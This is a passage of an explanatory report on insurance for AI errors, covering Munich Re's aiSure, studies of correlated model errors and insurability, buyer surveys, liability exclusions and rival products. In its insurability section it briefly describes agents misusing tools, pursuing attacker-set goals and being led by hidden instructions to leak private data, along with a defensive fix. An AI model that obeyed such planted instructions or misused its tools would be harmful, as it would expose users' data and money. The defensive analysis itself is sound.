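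This helps only if different models fail independently. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, IEEE ICSTW 2025), a study from Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, found that errors are often correlated. When several types of model were trained on the same Californian housing data, every pair had positively correlated errors, with some correlations above 0.7. Eight versions of one model, each missing a different piece of information about the houses, also had moderately to strongly correlated errors. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to classify financial news than among the study's image models.

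Li and colleagues also adapted the same foundation models to several different tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, especially when the tasks were similar. This is relevant to an insurer whose customers build different products on one model. However, the study compares eight language models and eight image models with one another and doesn't follow any of them over time, so it doesn't measure what happens after an update. The tasks were classification rather than writing, and the researchers deliberately did not optimise the models' accuracy. The study gives Munich Re good reason to worry about accumulation, but no correlation it could put directly into the formula for a portfolio of chatbots.

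*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes accumulation risk from AI as currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers.

### The Insurability Frontier

Munich Re has a commercial interest in how it sorts these risks. An outside comparison comes from Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which first appeared in May 2026. They use six criteria for an insurable risk:

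- losses are random
- the insurer can estimate their probability and size
- losses are independent of one another
- the largest possible loss has a limit
- the premium is acceptable to both sides
- the customer does not cause the loss on purpose

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each pair, they recorded whether the insurer publicly covers the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter unclear or has no known position. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the policy. Their results therefore describe what insurers advertise, and the researchers say a study of policy wordings would find substantially less cover.

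The paper places hallucinations in the most insurable of four tiers and rates them as meeting all six criteria. Bias is in the same tier, but with doubts about independence, price and the insurer's ability to estimate losses. Both placements largely agree with Munich Re's. Copyright infringement is also in the top tier, whereas Munich Re's white paper treats it as much more uncertain. The difference is mostly one of method, since many insurers advertise copyright cover. For the same reason, the paper's finding that aiSure covers copyright can't resolve the conflict between NBC News and the FAQ.

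Leung and colleagues find that aiSure publicly covers 12 of the 55 threats, including hallucinations, bias and drift. They find no public position on ten threats specific to AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. These threats include agents misusing their tools or pursuing a goal set by an attacker. Several other insurers advertise cover for such threats. Munich Re's procedure would be hard to apply to agents because the procedure relies on a single task with a clearly defined output. The cost of an agent's error is also harder to predict. A chatbot that misstates a refund rule might cost the airline €5, but an agent with access to the payment system could send refunds to thousands of people before anyone noticed.

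Leung and colleagues recommend changing some agents before buying insurance for them. An agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages is vulnerable to hidden instructions that make it leak the data. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

The researchers consider the failure of a widely used foundation model to be the only new problem for insurance theory. Losses would not be independent, the total would have no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium that reflected the worst case. No product in the study covers the accumulated losses. The researchers note that aiSure's limits on each guarantee contain the damage to Munich Re but do not solve the problem for the market. They expect insurers to cap or exclude losses from such failures well before catastrophe bonds or government support become available.

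A hallucination can fall in either the most or the least insurable tier, depending on its cause. Leung and colleagues treat hallucinations as independent from one company to another, but their example of a foundation model failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain questions. If an update made the airline's chatbot invent refund rules, other companies' chatbots might start making similar errors on the same day. Whether the insurer paid the airline could then depend on how the policy treats failures at the model's provider.

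## How customers and other insurers have responded

Businesses that use generative AI tell researchers they want insurance for it, but there is little public evidence of how much they have bought.

### What buyers say they want

Von Gablenz, who sells this insurance for Munich Re, told NBC News that demand for it had risen because generative AI had made businesses more aware of the risks. He gave no figures. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the Canadian start-up Armilla and also sells the insurance, said in the same article that demand was growing almost daily.

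The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, has published more detailed evidence in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). In February 2025 it surveyed 100 people online in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All 600 worked for organisations that used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, and had some say in the choice of policy.

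More than 90% of respondents wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would add at least 10% to their organisation's whole insurance bill to get it. For a company that spends €500,000 a year on insurance, that is at least another €50,000. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution, which seems right, since respondents didn't have to spend any money to say yes. NBC News reported the 90% figure as a share of all businesses, but the survey left out companies that don't use generative AI.

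Cybersecurity was the risk that most respondents wanted to insure, ahead of liability to customers and suppliers. Inaccurate or misleading output was the failure they had most often encountered or heard about, at 35%. Severe failures made businesses keener on insurance, but frequent minor ones did not clearly do so. This is awkward for Munich Re, which presents aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses.

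The link with severe failures also suggests adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. An insurer that charged everyone an average price would lose money on them. Munich Re's tests give the company some protection, because it can charge more to insure a bad model or refuse to insure it.

Munich Re does not appear to have published aiSure's premium income, the number of policies it has sold, or any payment for a hallucination. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at Munich Re's partner Mosaic, says that the product already has claims experience, but does not give the number or size of the claims. In November 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quoted the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying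 that most companies still had not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap, but nobody has published sales figures that contradict her.

### The MKIII loan model

One of the best-documented aiSure customers is MKIII, an American start-up with 11 employees that screens loan applicants for credit unions and community banks. According to Munich Re's *Case Study*, its model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on over 5 million loan records. The model predicts defaults and writes no text, so it cannot invent facts as a chatbot does. Von Gablenz nevertheless told the Financial Times, in an article about this deal, that even the best model will sometimes hallucinate.

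Insurance Business reports that the insurance pays if borrowers default more often than predicted because of "excess errors" in the model. It does not cover defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulations, but these causes are hard to separate from model errors. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, and 36 borrowers default during a recession. If defaults on similar loans from other lenders were 50% above forecast, ten of the 16 extra defaults would be due to the recession and six to the model's errors. But the parties could easily disagree about which loans were similar.

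Munich Re describes its cover more broadly on the aiSure product page, including drift and "shifts in borrower behavior", which a recession would also cause. The two descriptions may refer to different policies. Munich Re insures losses that MKIII itself incurs, while Armilla evaluated the model and helped obtain cover from other reinsurers, including Greenlight Re.

MKIII said that lenders on its platform had together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. These are the closest thing to sales figures for this kind of insurance. On these figures, the premium is very roughly a tenth of the maximum payout, a far higher rate than homeowners pay for fire insurance.

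The lenders had a particular reason to pay for the insurance. They must hold capital against their loans in case borrowers default, and the insurance lets them hold less. "The main value is the capital relief," MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler told the Financial Times. An airline that insures its chatbot gets no capital relief, so the MKIII deal is weak evidence of demand for hallucination cover.

### Mosaic x aiSure

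Mosaic's partnership with Munich Re is aimed more directly at AI vendors in general. Mixides (2026) reports in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* that the policies cover up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber insurance staff assess customers and sell the policies, while Munich Re contributes technical expertise. Von Gablenz said the arrangement brings aiSure's experience "to the reinsurance side".

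The policy pays when a model misses an agreed performance threshold and, according to Business Insurance, does not require an allegation of negligence. Technology companies usually buy errors and omissions insurance, which pays for claims that they did their work badly. But a vendor may owe its customer money under a performance guarantee even if it was not negligent in building and testing its chatbot, and Mosaic's policy covers that debt. Mixides calls the policy's structure "parametric-like" because payment depends on a measurement, as in a storm policy that pays when the wind passes a certain speed.

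Bertram's examples of thresholds are valuing a property within 10% of its sale price, detecting 95% of defects in a factory, and detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions. In each case somebody eventually learns the right answer. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic needs past data comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes before it can offer cover. A chatbot vendor will rarely have such data unless it has paid people to grade thousands of answers. The policy covers hallucinations, according to Mixides, but vendors of predictive models will find it much easier to buy.

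### Exclusions and silent AI cover

A company sued over a chatbot's answer would probably turn first to the policies it already has. Many of these provide silent AI cover, which means they pay for AI losses only because their wording neither mentions nor excludes AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that general liability, professional liability and cyber policies absorbed such losses this way for years. However, Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* calls it an unanswered question how existing policies respond when AI goes wrong. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 60% of medium and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI risks.

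Some firms may have lost their coverage for AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such claims. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Because it includes alleged use, the insurer might refuse to defend an employer even if a customer wrongly claimed that a chatbot had written an employee's email.

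Other insurers can use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for much of the American market. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional exclusions for general liability insurance:

| ISO form | Claims excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
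| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

These three forms would make little difference to an airline in Air Canada's position. Its customer lost money because of a false statement about fares. That loss is neither an injury nor property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered it anyway. The forms matter more to a company whose chatbot falsely accuses somebody of fraud, because personal and advertising injury coverage includes defamation.

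The phrase "arising out of" also makes the exclusions broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to it.

Insurers had filed 4,078 generative AI exclusions in American states by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, according to a count by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage that Rosanes reports. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and some applied to errors and omissions insurance, which is more likely to pay for bad advice. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CSIS, cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude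 AI damages.

These figures measure permission to use an exclusion, and an insurer with permission may still leave the exclusion out of many policies. One insurer can also account for many filings, since it files separately in each state. But the count omits insurers that don't have to file their forms with states. Jergler expects it to become clear how widely insurers use the exclusions only as customers renew their policies.

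Silent cover was shrinking in late 2026 but had not disappeared. In September, Rosanes's *Most carriers are silent on AI* (2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. Lyons, writing in December, says that silent cover is ending and expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

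AI exclusions should help Munich Re sell aiSure, but aiSure's performance cover is a poor substitute for the cover they remove, because it may not pay for a single expensive lawsuit. The AI Liabilities form of aiSure is a closer match, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB has also launched AI liability cover for small firms.

### Rival products

Several competitors cover lawsuits too. Armilla developed a policy with insurers at the Lloyd's of London market that pays legal costs and damages if a customer or other third party sues over an underperforming AI tool, according to the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*. Like Munich Re, Armilla tests a model before covering it. Urbain reports that it refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, offers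 up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents, including hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks.

Other sellers add AI cover to policies that businesses already buy. The broker Founder Shield includes "AI malfunction and hallucination" in professional liability cover, and CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. This approach may suit customers better. When Jia and colleagues asked which type of policy should cover generative AI, cyber insurance was the most popular answer, although over 40% also chose a separate AI policy.

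Some insurers want to sell cover for AI errors while others are trying to exclude it, mostly because they differ in what they can find out about the risk. A general liability insurer covers everything a company does and, as CSIS points out, cannot see which models the company runs or how it controls them. It may also worry that one faulty model will produce many claims at once. Munich Re and Armilla examine a particular model and limit their payout. CSIS puts the highest limits among specialist insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer, but the largest lawsuits can cost far more. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

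### Will AI insurance outgrow cyber insurance?

Von Gablenz told AFP that AI insurance could outgrow cyber insurance. He points out that cyber insurance also began as a niche product and became a market worth billions.

The early history of cyber insurance is similar to that of AI insurance. According to Lyons, insurers discovered about twenty years ago that their ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. They added exclusions, and a market for separate cyber policies developed. But Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO changed its standard liability policies. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors among products filed with state regulators.

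The available forecast offers little support for von Gablenz's prediction, at least for the next several years. Deloitte projects that annual AI insurance premiums will reach up to $4.8 billion by 2032. Munich Re has estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion for 2024, roughly three times as much. If AI premiums reached Deloitte's figure and then grew by 30% a year, they would not overtake cyber premiums until 2037, even if cyber premiums stayed at $15 billion. Ramakrishnan thinks Deloitte's figure is too low, and it could well be, given how quickly businesses are adopting AI. But he and von Gablenz both benefit when people expect a large market.

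The comparison also depends on where insurers record the premiums. Many customers say they would like AI cover added to a cyber policy. If most get it that way, AI could become a major source of insured losses even if AI insurance never becomes a large separate market.

Premium growth can also be a sign of trouble. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, recall that a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers, who responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Hallucinations should be somewhat easier to forecast because no attacker is changing tactics to cause them, but agents that strangers can manipulate are much more like the cyber risks that insurers misjudged.

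### Seat belts and "soft regulation"

Von Gablenz told NBC News that insurers' demands drove the broad adoption of seat belts, and that insurance could play the same role for AI. He has also reportedly described premiums as "soft regulation."

The seat belt is a doubtful example. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about one driver in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use rose sharply after 1984, when states began to make it compulsory. Insurers pressed for such rules, and in 1983 State Farm won a Supreme Court case against the government's repeal of a requirement for automatic belts or airbags. But here insurers were influencing ordinary regulation, and premiums had little to do with it. CSIS cites a better precedent, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers funded and whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

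Premiums may also give customers little incentive to reduce errors under the kind of cover Munich Re sells. In the earlier airline chatbot example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would save the airline €50,000 a year in errors it pays for itself. The expected payout on a policy covering only the excess was €9,000, so even if that fell to zero, the airline would save far less on its premium. Above the threshold, insurance creates moral hazard, because the airline has less incentive to fix the chatbot quickly when the insurer pays for each further error.

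Schwarcz and Wolff, writing for the Institute for Law & AI but giving their own views, doubt that insurers can do much to make AI safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers could go to a competitor if the checks were too intrusive. They then set premiums largely by revenue and industry, which gave companies little reason to improve their security. Insurers also had poor evidence about which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with generative AI and agents, and conclude that insurers will help clients limit their legal liability without making the systems much safer.

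They include chatbots that give customers wrong advice or prices among the risks that are hard to model. Their case is weaker here, because an insurer can test the chatbot directly instead of waiting for airlines to report incidents, although it still needs outside data on costs. The objection is much stronger for rare and severe harms, such as a chatbot's failure to respond to a suicidal user or an agent's help with a cyberattack. An insurer can't practically run enough test questions to learn how often these will lead to a claim, or how large the claim will be.

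Insurers can set conditions as well as prices, which is the best reply to concerns about clients' conduct. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require customers to manage risk instead of excluding AI from cover. AIUC has developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies can have their products tested against. The economist Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments set acceptable levels of risk and authorise private evaluators to check whether companies meet them. Insurers could then make compliance a condition of cover.

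Insurers' conditions improve safety only if they require the right safeguards. CSIS writes that cyber insurers' requirements largely shaped corporate security, but that the market never developed a reliable way to verify it. Companies may therefore have adopted the controls their insurers wanted without becoming much safer. Copying those controls would probably not help with AI, since Kenneally says that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want companies to report AI incidents to regulators, which would give insurers better evidence about which safeguards to require.
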